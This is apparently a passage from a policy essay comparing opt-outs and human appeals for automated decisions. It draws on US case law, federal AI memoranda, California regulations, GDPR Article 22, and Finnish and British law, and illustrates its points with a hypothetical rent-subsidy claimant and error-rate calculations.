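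Hardly anyone asked what the human reviewer would do. Lyons and colleagues do ask whether the reviewer would check only the input data or also how the algorithm worked. They also ask whether the reviewer would make a completely new decision, and if so, under which rules and with which information. They leave the answers to policymakers and the organisations concerned. This is a large gap, since an agency could satisfy a demand for "human review" with two clerks checking records or with a department full of caseworkers.

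Lyons and colleagues quote the law professor Margot Kaminski, who doubted that a company whose interests differ from those of its users would provide adequate process and fair results. A government agency with a backlog and a fixed budget is in a similar position, so a statute that grants a right to contest should also specify the depth of review and the reviewer's powers, rather than leave them to the agency.

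### Whether the money stops first

Even a thorough review can come too late. Two American cases from the 1970s, both about decisions by officials, show how much it matters whether the review comes before or after payments stop.

In *Goldberg*, New York City residents challenged how the city ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible had to discuss the doubts with that person first. The caseworker could then recommend ending the payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped immediately. The recipient could get a full hearing before an independent state officer, with oral evidence and cross-examination,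 only after the payments had stopped. Recipients who won were paid the money they had missed.

New York thus offered a check of the record before the cut and something close to a fresh decision after it. The rules required a hearing within 10 working days of the request and a ruling within 12 more, but the government conceded that it did not meet these deadlines.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that this combination was not good enough. A person wrongly cut off from welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the daily search for food and shelter makes it harder to fight the decision. The court required a hearing before the payments stopped. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with detailed reasons, and they could present their case orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken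 part in the original determination, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

This first hearing did not have to look like a trial or produce a full written opinion. A state could also hold just the full hearing if it kept paying benefits until that hearing was over. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people its officials believed were not entitled to benefits, including some who were committing fraud. The majority accepted that the state would probably never recover much of that money, but thought the recipient's need outweighed the cost.

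Six years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Mathews*. A state agency had asked Eldridge, who received disability benefits, about his health and had obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It told him it believed his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point about his condition in writing. The agency confirmed its view and his benefits stopped.

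Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider his case from scratch, usually with different staff. After that he could have had a hearing before an administrative law judge, asked an appeals council for further review, and finally gone to court, where the judges would have had to accept findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. But it took more than a year to get as far as a decision from the hearing. Eldridge sued instead, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before he lost his benefits.

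The U.S. Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the function involved and the financial and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

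On the first factor, the court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so losing them would usually cause less hardship than losing welfare. On the second, it noted that these decisions rested mainly on written medical reports. Eldridge's representative could inspect the reports, and Eldridge could respond in writing before his benefits were cut, so an oral hearing would add little. On the third, it expected that most people would request a hearing if doing so kept their benefits going, and that this would involve considerable public expense. The court therefore concluded that a written exchange before the cut and a full hearing afterwards were enough.

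Justice Brennan, who had written the majority opinion in *Goldberg*, dissented. He called the prediction of limited hardship speculative and pointed to indications that the Eldridge family had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay does not undo such harm, even when it is paid in full.

The two rulings differ on who bears the risk during an appeal. The agency may pay out money it cannot recover if payments continue, while claimants may go without money they are owed if payments stop. In the disability scheme, people who won their appeals got full back pay, and the government could try to recover overpayments, except from some people who were not at fault. Continuing payments also gives an agency a reason to handle appeals quickly.

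Neither ruling helps Ruth much as a new claimant, because both concerned people who were already receiving benefits, and she has no payments to continue. Suppose instead that she had received the subsidy for a year before a routine automated check found the double entry. The first *Mathews* factor would then favor her, since people get a rent subsidy because they need it. The second is less clear. The evidence against her is a payroll record, which she cannot cross-examine, and a payslip would rebut it better than oral testimony. A court might well decide that a written exchange before the cut was enough. That could be adequate for Ruth, provided that the letter mentioned the $2,200 and a caseworker read her reply.

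Part of the reasoning in *Mathews* fits automated decisions badly. The U.S. Supreme Court said that procedure should be shaped by the risk of error in the general run of cases, not by rare exceptions. An income test that works for nearly everyone would look very safe by that standard, but the rare exceptions, like Ruth, are the people who most need an appeal.

### Remedies, and fixing the cause

If Ruth wins, the agency should pay the subsidy from the date she was first entitled to it. By then, she may also have paid late fees or borrowed money. Many of the Australian submissions called for remedies beyond a new decision, including compensation and reversal of the decision's other effects. For example, someone wrongly accused of fraud by an automated system may need the agency to withdraw a debt notice and correct records it has sent elsewhere.

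The reviewer should then tell whoever runs the payroll link that it counts some wages twice, because other workers at the warehouse could face the same refusal. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time may not notice a pattern, so the agency needs someone to compare successful appeals, look for common causes, and have the authority to stop or change the system.

This is relevant to whether individuals should have to challenge automated decisions at all. Audits and impact assessments examine a whole system and can find faults that no single claimant could see, such as discrimination against a group. American proposals for regulating algorithms have tended to favour them over individual appeals. The argument for a personal right to contest decisions starts from the rule of law, under which people should be able to answer a decision that seriously affects them. A practical argument is that an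 auditor with a sample of claims may never come across the warehouse, whereas Ruth knows what she earns. A group at Monash University argued in one of the Australian submissions that without such challenges a failing system could go undetected for a long time.

For an appeal to work, claimants need proper notice and a usable explanation, and reviewers must be willing to believe the computer could be wrong. Reviewers with a strong automation bias tend to reject good objections along with bad ones. Thorough reviews also use up some of the money automation was supposed to save, so an agency will be tempted to keep them shallow.

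The auditing firm KPMG argued in its submission that the burden should not rest solely on victims, and that organisations should look for harm themselves. An appeal system can even hinder this. Lyons and colleagues cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that governments have pointed to the existence of appeals when resisting reform. They also describe Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, now known as robodebt, in which a tribunal overturned individual debts because of systemic faults. The government kept using the system, and many people who received debt notices never appealed.

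## Laws that let an appeal replace an opt-out

From December 2024 to April 2025, US federal agencies had to offer both an opt-out and an appeal when artificial intelligence (AI) affected people's rights. After the change of president, the government kept the appeal requirement but dropped the opt-out. In California, a business can avoid offering an opt-out by offering an appeal. European law bans solely automated decisions, but a legislature can lift the ban if it provides safeguards, and a review after the decision can meet that condition.

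### The short life of the federal opt-out

The opt-out came from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum better known by its number, M-24-10. OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, is the White House office that turns the president's policies into instructions for agencies. The memo gave binding force to much of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had bound nobody. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found whole phrases from the Blueprint in the memo's paragraph on appeals. (Friedler helped to write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she knows the history well but is not a neutral judge of it.)

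M-24-10 set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights or access to important government services. Agencies had to adopt the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. One practice required agencies to let people "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative", in a way that was prominent, readily available and accessible. OMB considered the opt-out especially important where people could reasonably expect an alternative, or where some of them would otherwise struggle to get the service.

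The duty applied only "where practicable", and it did not cover AI that an agency used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. An agency's chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, could also waive the opt-out on either of two special grounds. The first was that a human alternative would make the service less fair, for instance by disadvantaging a legally protected group. The second was that an opt-out "would impose undue hardship on the agency".

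The fraud exemption makes sense because people who are cheating would opt out of any software that was good at catching them. The exemption did little for honest people whom the software flagged by mistake, but they kept their other protections. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from AI, and it gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. Where people had a right to appeal, the notice had to explain it. Because the exemption included the word "solely", an agency could not have used it for a system that both calculated benefits and looked for fraud.

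The fairness waiver reflected the sceptics' point that human decisions can be worse than automated ones, and it put the burden of proof on the agency. The hardship waiver is harder to defend, because an agency that had already let most of its caseworkers go, leaving people with few to turn to, could have shown hardship more easily than one that had kept them.

M-24-10 already protected the appeal better than the opt-out. Agencies had to provide timely human consideration and a possible remedy to people who contested the effects of AI, again where practicable, and this requirement had no special waiver for hardship. Agencies could build on their existing appeals. An agency that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight, which was not required of an agency that could not offer an opt-out.

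None of this would have helped Ruth, even if a federal agency had handled her rent subsidy. The memo did not count software as AI if it followed only rules that people had defined. That excluded the program that refused Ruth, which simply added up payroll entries and compared the total with a limit. The opt-out could have covered a model that had learned from past claims which new ones to refuse.

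### What the replacement dropped and kept

On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memo keeps the same definition of AI, which excludes purely rule-based software. It merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, and still requires agencies to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them.

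The minimum practices no longer include an opt-out or a duty to notify people of adverse decisions. An opt-out remains only for small, temporary pilot programmes, which are exempt from the minimum practices if, among other conditions, people can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. An agency may therefore have to offer a choice while it tests a system on a few hundred people, but can withdraw that choice when the system starts deciding everyone's case.

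When AI has played a part in a decision, agencies must still give the people affected "access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", but only "when appropriate". They may extend or adapt an existing appeals process, and they should not burden people unnecessarily. They no longer have to arrange other human oversight where an appeal is impossible.

Some flexibility is reasonable because "high-impact" covers very different uses of AI. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs uses high-impact AI to help review colonoscopy results, and a patient who doubts the result needs a second medical opinion more than an appeal. But the memo does not specify when an appeal is appropriate, so an agency could interpret the phrase generously or use it to avoid the duty to offer one.

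M-24-10 already let chief AI officers waive any minimum practice, including the appeal. The new memo keeps that general power but drops the two extra grounds for waiving an opt-out. To waive a practice, the officer must find in writing that compliance would on balance make people less safe or endanger their rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to essential work. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons. As written, these requirements are stricter than those for the old hardship waiver.

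Friedler and Selbst were struck mainly by how much the two memos had in common. The second is about a third shorter (roughly 9,700 words against 14,700), so it is often hard to tell whether a missing phrase reflects a change of policy or just editing. But they think the second memo dropped notice and the opt-out deliberately, as part of a shift from individual rights towards managing risk across a whole system. They suggest this may mean a move away from any individual right or redress.

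That last suggestion goes a bit too far, since an appeal is a form of individual redress and they list it among the practices that survived. Cost may be part of the explanation. Agencies that refuse benefits usually have an appeals process already, and both memos let them reuse it. An opt-out would often have needed a new notice, a new queue and new staff.

Losing the notice may matter more to appellants than losing the opt-out. Another law may still require a refusal letter to explain how to appeal, but M-25-21's minimum practices do not require the letter to mention AI. People who don't know that software produced the result may not think to ask what data it used.

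The change soon reached the inventory of AI uses that agencies must publish each year. The form in OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) included questions about whether a rights-impacting or safety-impacting system had an appeal process and whether people could opt out in favour of a human. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) keeps the first question and omits the second, so an agency that chose to keep its opt-out would have no field in which to report it.

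### How agencies applied the new rules in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories.

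Even a complete inventory would not show how each appeal process works, which is the main question. The form has a multiple-choice question on whether there is an established appeal process, but no field for describing it. An agency could give the same answer whether reviewers decide each case afresh or clerks glance at the file.

Formal waivers were rare. FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories did not mention them, and the one it described, at the Department of Energy, concerned an independent review of a document search tool. Reclassifying a system was a simpler way to avoid the minimum practices, which apply only to high-impact AI. The Department of Energy moved two AI office assistants out of that category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These corrections seem sensible, because people don't need to appeal against tools like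 these. But agencies classify their own systems, so they also control whether anyone gets an appeal.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has argued more broadly for leaving AI uses out of the high-impact category. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM says the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system; the official's own review has to justify the decision. On this basis, OPM considers that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

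If the official does that work properly, the applicant has already had a human decision and has less need for a special appeal. If the official only skims the output and approves it, OPM's argument should fail. The rejected applicant would have trouble proving this, though, and might never learn that AI was involved.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's own AI policy (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results that go into a final departmental document. Its operative sections provide for public feedback and a contact point for questions about AI, but no opt-out or appeal for people affected by a decision. Offices can request a waiver for "a compelling business reason", and must then set a waiver period and milestones for compliance. Under the policy, staff must also follow existing federal requirements, so the duty in M-25-21 to provide an appeal should still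 apply.

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that the waivers need no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. A strict reading of that condition would prevent the department from using the directive to escape the annual recertification and public summaries that OMB requires, but someone would have to insist on that reading.

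Staff shortages may threaten appeals more than waivers do. In October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will 2026) reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture had called human involvement in AI "untenable". Human involvement in routine use is different from human review on appeal, but an agency with too few people for routine involvement may well struggle to review appeals too.

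### California's exchange

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover businesses that use automated technology to make a "significant decision" about someone, such as whether to hire them. Section 7221(a) gives people the right to opt out, but section 7221(b)(1) excuses a business from offering the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The business, not the person affected, decides whether to offer an appeal instead.

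The appeal has to meet certain standards. The business must designate a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret and use the output of the system that made the decision;
- reviews and analyses that output, along with any other information relevant to changing the decision;
- considers whatever the person submits in support of the appeal;
- has the authority to change the decision on the basis of this analysis.

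The reviewer may also look at other sources but does not have to. The business must explain clearly how to appeal, and appealing must be easy and take few steps.

The reviewer must consider new evidence from the person, so this appeal is more than a check of the record. But it doesn't guarantee a fresh decision, because the reviewer has no duty to investigate and no rule stops them from giving weight to the first outcome. Suppose a large private landlord rejected Ruth because its screening software had counted her wages twice. The reviewer would have to consider a payslip if she sent one. But if she wrote only that the figure looked wrong, the reviewer could telephone the warehouse or just recheck the payroll data.

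The list closely resembles the regulations' standard for human involvement. The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business at all if a human takes part in each decision, knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The exception therefore lets a business do much the same human work only when someone complains, rather than in every case.

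If a business does offer the opt-out and someone uses it before the business has started processing their data with the technology, the business must not start. If they opt out later, the business must stop as soon as feasibly possible, and within 15 business days, and must tell its contractors and anyone else processing the data for this purpose to stop. But the regulations do not say that a late opt-out cancels a decision the business has already made. Software that screens applicants in seconds would usually finish long before the 15-day deadline, so people who opt out late may need an appeal, which the business has no duty to offer.

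A business must notify people at or before the point when it collects their data. The notice must explain how to opt out and how the business would decide the case of someone who did. If the business relies on the appeal exception, the notice must explain how to appeal instead. People therefore learn about the appeal before a decision is made, whereas the federal memo no longer requires a notice even afterwards.

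Opting out is also simpler than appealing in that a business may not demand a formally verified request before honouring an opt-out. For appeals, it must follow the regulations' identity verification rules. These rules make sense because an appeal may reveal personal information to whoever files it, but they add a step for the person appealing.

Under two further exceptions, a business does not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal. One covers certain tools for hiring and admissions, and the other covers certain tools for allocating work and pay. In both cases, the business must use the tool only for that purpose, and the tool must work for it and not discriminate unlawfully.

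None of these duties applies to government, because the regulations bind a "business" and give government entities as an example of a "nonbusiness". A California housing department could therefore refuse Ruth automatically without offering her the opt-out or the appeal in section 7221. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules. Nobody yet knows how many businesses will offer the appeal instead of the opt-out.

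### Article 22: a ban or a right to object

In the European Union, Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether people have to invoke this right or whether it bans such decisions unless an exception applies. If people have to invoke it, it works like an opt-out, and the agency can automate decisions about everyone who doesn't object. A ban would apply even if nobody objected.

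The wording favours the first reading. The article describes a right, and it is in the same chapter as the rights to see one's data or have it erased, which people exercise by asking. The EU adopted a directive on police data on the same day as the GDPR. That directive expressly requires countries to prohibit comparable decisions, so the drafters evidently could have worded the article as a ban.

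The exceptions favour reading Article 22 as a ban rather than a right to object. One of them allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, which would be a strange requirement if the organisation could go ahead until the person objected. A ban also protects people who have never heard of Article 22. Europe's data protection authorities adopted this reading in their joint guidelines.

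In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the authorities in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. It also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke. For Ruth a prohibition is much better than an opt-out, because a caseworker would have to be involved in her claim even if she knew nothing about her rights.

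The exception to the ban that matters most to agencies is Article 22(2)(b), which permits a solely automated decision if an EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The other two exceptions cover contracts and explicit consent. Article 22(3) lists minimum safeguards, including human intervention, for those two but not for decisions that a law authorises.

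Read literally, the GDPR would let a legislature authorise automated refusals without giving anyone access to a human. But its recitals mention human intervention as a safeguard in every case, and the court relied on them in the SCHUFA judgment when it said that suitable measures include at least the safeguards listed in Article 22(3). Neither the article nor the judgment requires a human to be available before the decision. A law can therefore let the agency automate the whole caseload and provide a person only for those who complain afterwards. It can also add an opt-out, as German tax law does with its free-text field.

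### Finland and Britain choose later review

Finland took the first course. In 2019 its parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without an adequate legal basis. General rules in force since May 2023 provided that basis by amending the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how Finnish authorities decide cases.

Under these rules, an authority can automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The system must follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes software that learns its own rules from data. The person must be able to request a correction free of charge, unless the decision grants what they asked for. An official must decide the correction request. The authority must state in the decision that it was automated.

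Finland gives people no general right to opt out beforehand. It allows authorities to automate decisions like Ruth's income test, so the system could refuse her. She would learn from the letter that no official had looked at her claim, and could then send her payslip to someone who had to look at it. Finnish authorities also have a general duty to investigate cases adequately, so the review should be more than a quick check of the file.

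The American memos and the Finnish law cover almost opposite kinds of software. The memos exclude systems that only follow human-written rules, and Finland permits full automation only by such systems. If an American agency automated Ruth's income test, M-25-21 would therefore not require it to offer her anything, whereas in Finland she would be entitled to a free human review.

Britain has moved towards later review in stages. The Data Protection Act 1998 allowed the same advance notice as the Cayman law. The Data Protection Act 2018, which accompanied the GDPR, dropped this for decisions authorised by law. Instead, an organisation had to tell people that it had made a decision automatically, and they then had a month to ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated.

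The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further by replacing the British version of Article 22 with provisions that have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions without needing a special exception, as long as they give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so automating a disability benefit is harder than automating an income test.

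Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. If regulations treated a brief look by an official as meaningful, decisions made that way would no longer count as solely automated, and people would lose the right to have a human intervene.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The draft replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that organisations may make such decisions only on the basis of contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent, which are the existing exceptions to that right. Under the draft, an automated decision can also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

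The draft would largely end the argument about whether people have to invoke Article 22, because nobody could read the article as an opt-out any more. Supporters can call the draft a clarification, since the three situations stay the same. Critics have reason to worry about the change in emphasis, especially in the contract clause, which would make it easier for a bank or insurer to say that it needed to automate.

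The draft would change less for agencies, because they mostly rely on authorisation by law, and it keeps both that basis and the requirement for safeguards. A country could still choose later review, as Finland has, or add an opt-out. The Commission can only propose the text, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must agree on before it can replace the current article.

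### How general the move is

Only the American federal government and Britain have clearly removed an opt-out they once required. Both opt-outs were already weak, because the American one allowed waivers and the British one rarely applied to decisions made under a statute. California's regulations instead add duties that businesses did not previously have under its privacy rules. Finland gave its authorities a firmer legal basis for automation, on the condition that people could appeal.

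Other countries fit the pattern less well. German taxpayers have both an opt-out and an appeal. South Koreans have a right to refuse a decision, but it works much like an appeal. Brazil's appeal need not involve a human. Calling this a worldwide move from opt-outs to appeals would therefore be an exaggeration. Still, none of these laws treats an opt-out as indispensable, and several treat later human review as an adequate replacement.

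Appeals are more practical to require than opt-outs because governments were hearing appeals against officials' decisions long before they automated anything, so a legislature doesn't have to invent a new procedure. However, most of these laws say little about how thorough the review must be. California's regulations describe the reviewer's work in the most detail, but they do not apply to government.

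| Who decides | Opt-out before the decision | Human review after the decision | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies under M-24-10, December 2024 to April 2025 | Required where practicable | Required where practicable | No opt-out for AI used solely against fraud; waivers for unfairness or undue hardship |
| US federal agencies under M-25-21 | Only in pilots, when possible | Required when appropriate | Covers only high-impact AI; waivers possible |
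| California businesses, by 1 January 2027 | Required unless the business offers an appeal or another exception applies | Required only if the business relies on the appeal exception | Does not bind government |
| EU agencies with no law authorising automation | Unnecessary, because the ban applies without a request | Ordinary appeals against officials' decisions | Contract and consent exceptions, which agencies seldom use |
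| EU agencies with a law authorising automation | Only if that law adds one, as in German income tax | Required as a safeguard | National law sets the details |
| Finnish authorities | No general right | Free request for correction, which an official decides | Not required if the decision grants the request |
| British public bodies and businesses | No general right | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Applies only without meaningful human involvement |

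## Who uses each route and which errors it corrects

When a law accepts an appeal in place of an opt-out, people lose little if appeals correct as many mistakes as the opt-out would have prevented. That depends on how well officials decide appeals and on how many of the people who receive wrong decisions reach an official.

### What people know when they choose

Someone deciding whether to opt out has to guess whether the automated system will get their case wrong. When Ruth fills in the form for her rent subsidy, she knows her own circumstances but not what the payroll records contain. She might foresee trouble if her circumstances were hard to fit into the form, for example if she had a child who lived with her every other week, but she would have no warning of a duplicate payroll entry. By the time she considers an appeal, she knows that the system refused her, and if the letter mentions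 $2,200 in earnings, she also knows why.

The two rights therefore attract different people. Those who opt out include people who know their case is unusual, people who distrust computers in general, and some who hope for a lenient caseworker. Many of them would have got the right result from the system anyway. Appeals come from people who have lost something, a group that includes everyone wrongly refused.

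Both routes miss some errors. A claimant whose payment is $15 short may never notice, and one who is overpaid has no reason to complain until the agency asks for the money back. An appeal almost never prevents an overpayment, but a caseworker handling an opted-out claim might happen to, because caseworkers check for overpayments as well as underpayments.

### Shavell's case for appeals

The economist Steven Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should allow appeals when it could spend the money on better first decisions. He answered that the losers have information about which decisions were wrong. If people with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal, the reviewing body sees a small set of cases, many of them wrongly decided, and society corrects mistakes without paying to examine every case twice.

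A person appeals if the chance of winning times the value of winning exceeds the cost of appealing. Suppose the rent subsidy is worth $3,600 over a year and an appeal costs $400 in lost shifts and travel. A competent reviewer grants 80% of appeals against wrong refusals and 10% of appeals against correct ones. A wrongly refused claimant can expect $2,880 on average from appealing, so she appeals, while a correctly refused claimant doesn't, because she can expect only $360, which is less than the cost. The reviewer therefore gets only the real errors, without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

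The sorting fails easily. If careless reviewers grant 45% of all appeals regardless of merit, both claimants can expect $1,620 and both appeal. If the cost rises to $3,000, neither appeals. In this calculation a modest cost is useful because it keeps out weak appeals, but Ruth earns $1,100 a month and may not have $400 to spend even on a strong appeal.

The argument holds in a benefits office only if Ruth receives the letter and understands that she can appeal. She needs reasons, because knowing her own wages doesn't help her if she doesn't know that they are in dispute. She also needs enough time to get a payslip, and she has to be willing to draw attention to herself. Someone who fears a fraud investigation, or fears losing the part of an award that the agency did grant, may let an obvious mistake stand. These obstacles reduce the number of appeals. They also make the remaining appeals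 a worse guide to where the errors are, because they deter people according to their health, money and confidence with paperwork, which have little to do with whether the decision was wrong.

Edward Schwartz's reply, *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, questioned Shavell's assumption that reviewers infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. If only people with wrong decisions appealed, a reviewer who knew this could grant every appeal unread. But people who had been correctly refused would soon hear about it and appeal too, so an appeal would no longer indicate a wrong decision. In a benefits agency, reviewers may more often assume the opposite, that most appellants don't have good grounds. Under either assumption, the review is useful only if the reviewer looks at the evidence.

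Appeals can also improve first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the threat of reversal discourages decision-makers from straying far from the right result. If they can predict which decisions would lead to an appeal, they avoid making them, and the benefit comes without many actual appeals. Software does not mind being overruled. For automated decisions the threat has to work on the managers who run the system, which means that lost appeals must cost them something they care about. (It could also work in reverse, if managers take less care with the software because they expect the appeals staff to catch its mistakes.)

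Automation also changes Shavell's comparison. In a court, better first decisions take more of a judge's time in every case, whereas Ruth's agency would pay only once for a check for duplicate payroll entries. Appeals therefore look like a less economical way to correct repeated errors. They are still a good way to find facts that only the claimant knows, such as what a one-off payment was for.

### How many errors each route reaches

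Suppose that a system would wrongly refuse 10,000 people if no official ever intervened. All the figures that follow are invented. The share of these errors that appeals correct is:

**usable notice × appeal rate × reversal rate = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064**

Of the 10,000 people, 8,000 get a letter that explains clearly enough what happened and how to appeal. One in ten of them appeals, and reviewers reverse 80% of those 800 refusals. Appeals therefore correct 640 errors, or 6.4%.

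The share that opt-outs avoid is:

**opt-out rate × (1 − share the caseworker also gets wrong) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.015**

Here 200 of the 10,000 opt out before the system decides. Caseworkers still wrongly refuse 50 of them, perhaps because the payroll record misleads the caseworkers too. They decide the other 150 correctly, which is 1.5% of the 10,000.

On these figures, about 8.5% of people would have to opt out for the opt-out to avoid as many errors as appeals correct. The appeal's advantage depends on every factor in its formula. If the agency offers only a record check and reviewers reverse 20% of the refusals, appeals correct 160 errors, hardly more than the opt-out avoids. If the agency only reruns the same data through the same system, appeals correct none.

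An agency that offered both routes would deal with nearly 780 of the errors, since the 9,800 people who had not opted out could still appeal. More than nine in ten errors would remain.

The opt-out formula also leaves out the mistakes that caseworkers make but the system would not. Suppose that the 10,000 wrongful refusals came from 100,000 claims and that the system would have decided the other 90,000 correctly. If 2% of those claimants also opt out, caseworkers get 1,800 cases that the system would have decided correctly. An error rate of 5% on these cases produces 90 new mistakes, which reduces the net gain from the opt-out from 150 to 60. At 10%, there are 180 new mistakes, and by this count the opt-out does more harm than good. Some of the new mistakes would favour the claimant, and people whom a caseworker wrongly refuses can usually appeal. Still, the example illustrates the sceptics'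 argument, which is strongest where the system is accurate and many people opt out for no particular reason.

The opt-out looks better if it attracts the people the system would fail. A uniform 2% rate assumes that Ruth, who suspects nothing, is as likely to opt out as a claimant with an irregular income who knows that forms never fit her circumstances. If 10% of the people heading for a wrongful refusal opted out, and only 1% of everyone else, the opt-out would avoid 750 errors and create 45 at the same 5% error rate. A notice that explains which cases the system handles badly could therefore do more good than one that only offers a choice.

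Both formulas leave out time. A caseworker who decides an opted-out claim correctly spares the claimant the refusal, while someone who wins an appeal may have gone months without the money.

### How many people opt out

The 2% rate is a guess, because there seems to be no published count of how many people opt out of automated government decisions. In Germany, every income tax return contains the free-text field that brings in an official, but the nearest available figure there is the *Autofallquote*, the share of returns that tax offices process with no official involved. In Baden-Württemberg it was 12.61% in 2022, 12.88% in 2023 and 15.93% in 2024, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), a fact sheet on the state's tax offices.

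Officials were therefore involved in about 84% of that state's income tax cases in 2024. Those cases must include returns with an entry in the field as well as those selected by risk filters or at random, but the fact sheet gives no breakdown. Because officials already dealt with so many returns, even a precise count of entries would overstate how many people had avoided a fully automated decision by using the field.

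Governments are better at counting which channel people use. OFD Hessen's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of another state's tax administration, puts electronic filing at 86.3% of income tax returns. The other 13.7% did not necessarily come from people who had opted out of automated processing, because once an office has captured the data from a paper return, it can process that return like any other. Denmark's exemption from digital post is similarly limited as evidence, because it changes how official letters reach someone, not who makes the decisions in them.

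Figures on how people contact an agency can show how many cannot or will not use its online services, and so might miss an opt-out offered only on its website, but they don't measure how many want a person to decide their case. A pensioner who gets his letters on paper may be content with an automatic pension calculation, while someone who does everything on her phone may strongly prefer a caseworker.

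### How many people appeal, and how many win

The figures on appeals are much better, though most come from schemes in which people made some or all of the first decisions.

One large dataset covers Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many Americans choose as their form of Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. These plans often require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval of a treatment before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed to the insurer, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore changed about 9.3% of the refusals, while about 3.6 million refusals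 were never appealed.

The appeal rate had risen from 7.5% in 2019, while insurers kept reversing more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. This suggests that insurers would also reverse many of the refusals that nobody appeals. If only the few who appealed in 2019 had good cases, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed. This isn't proof, since the treatments and the rules also changed over those years.

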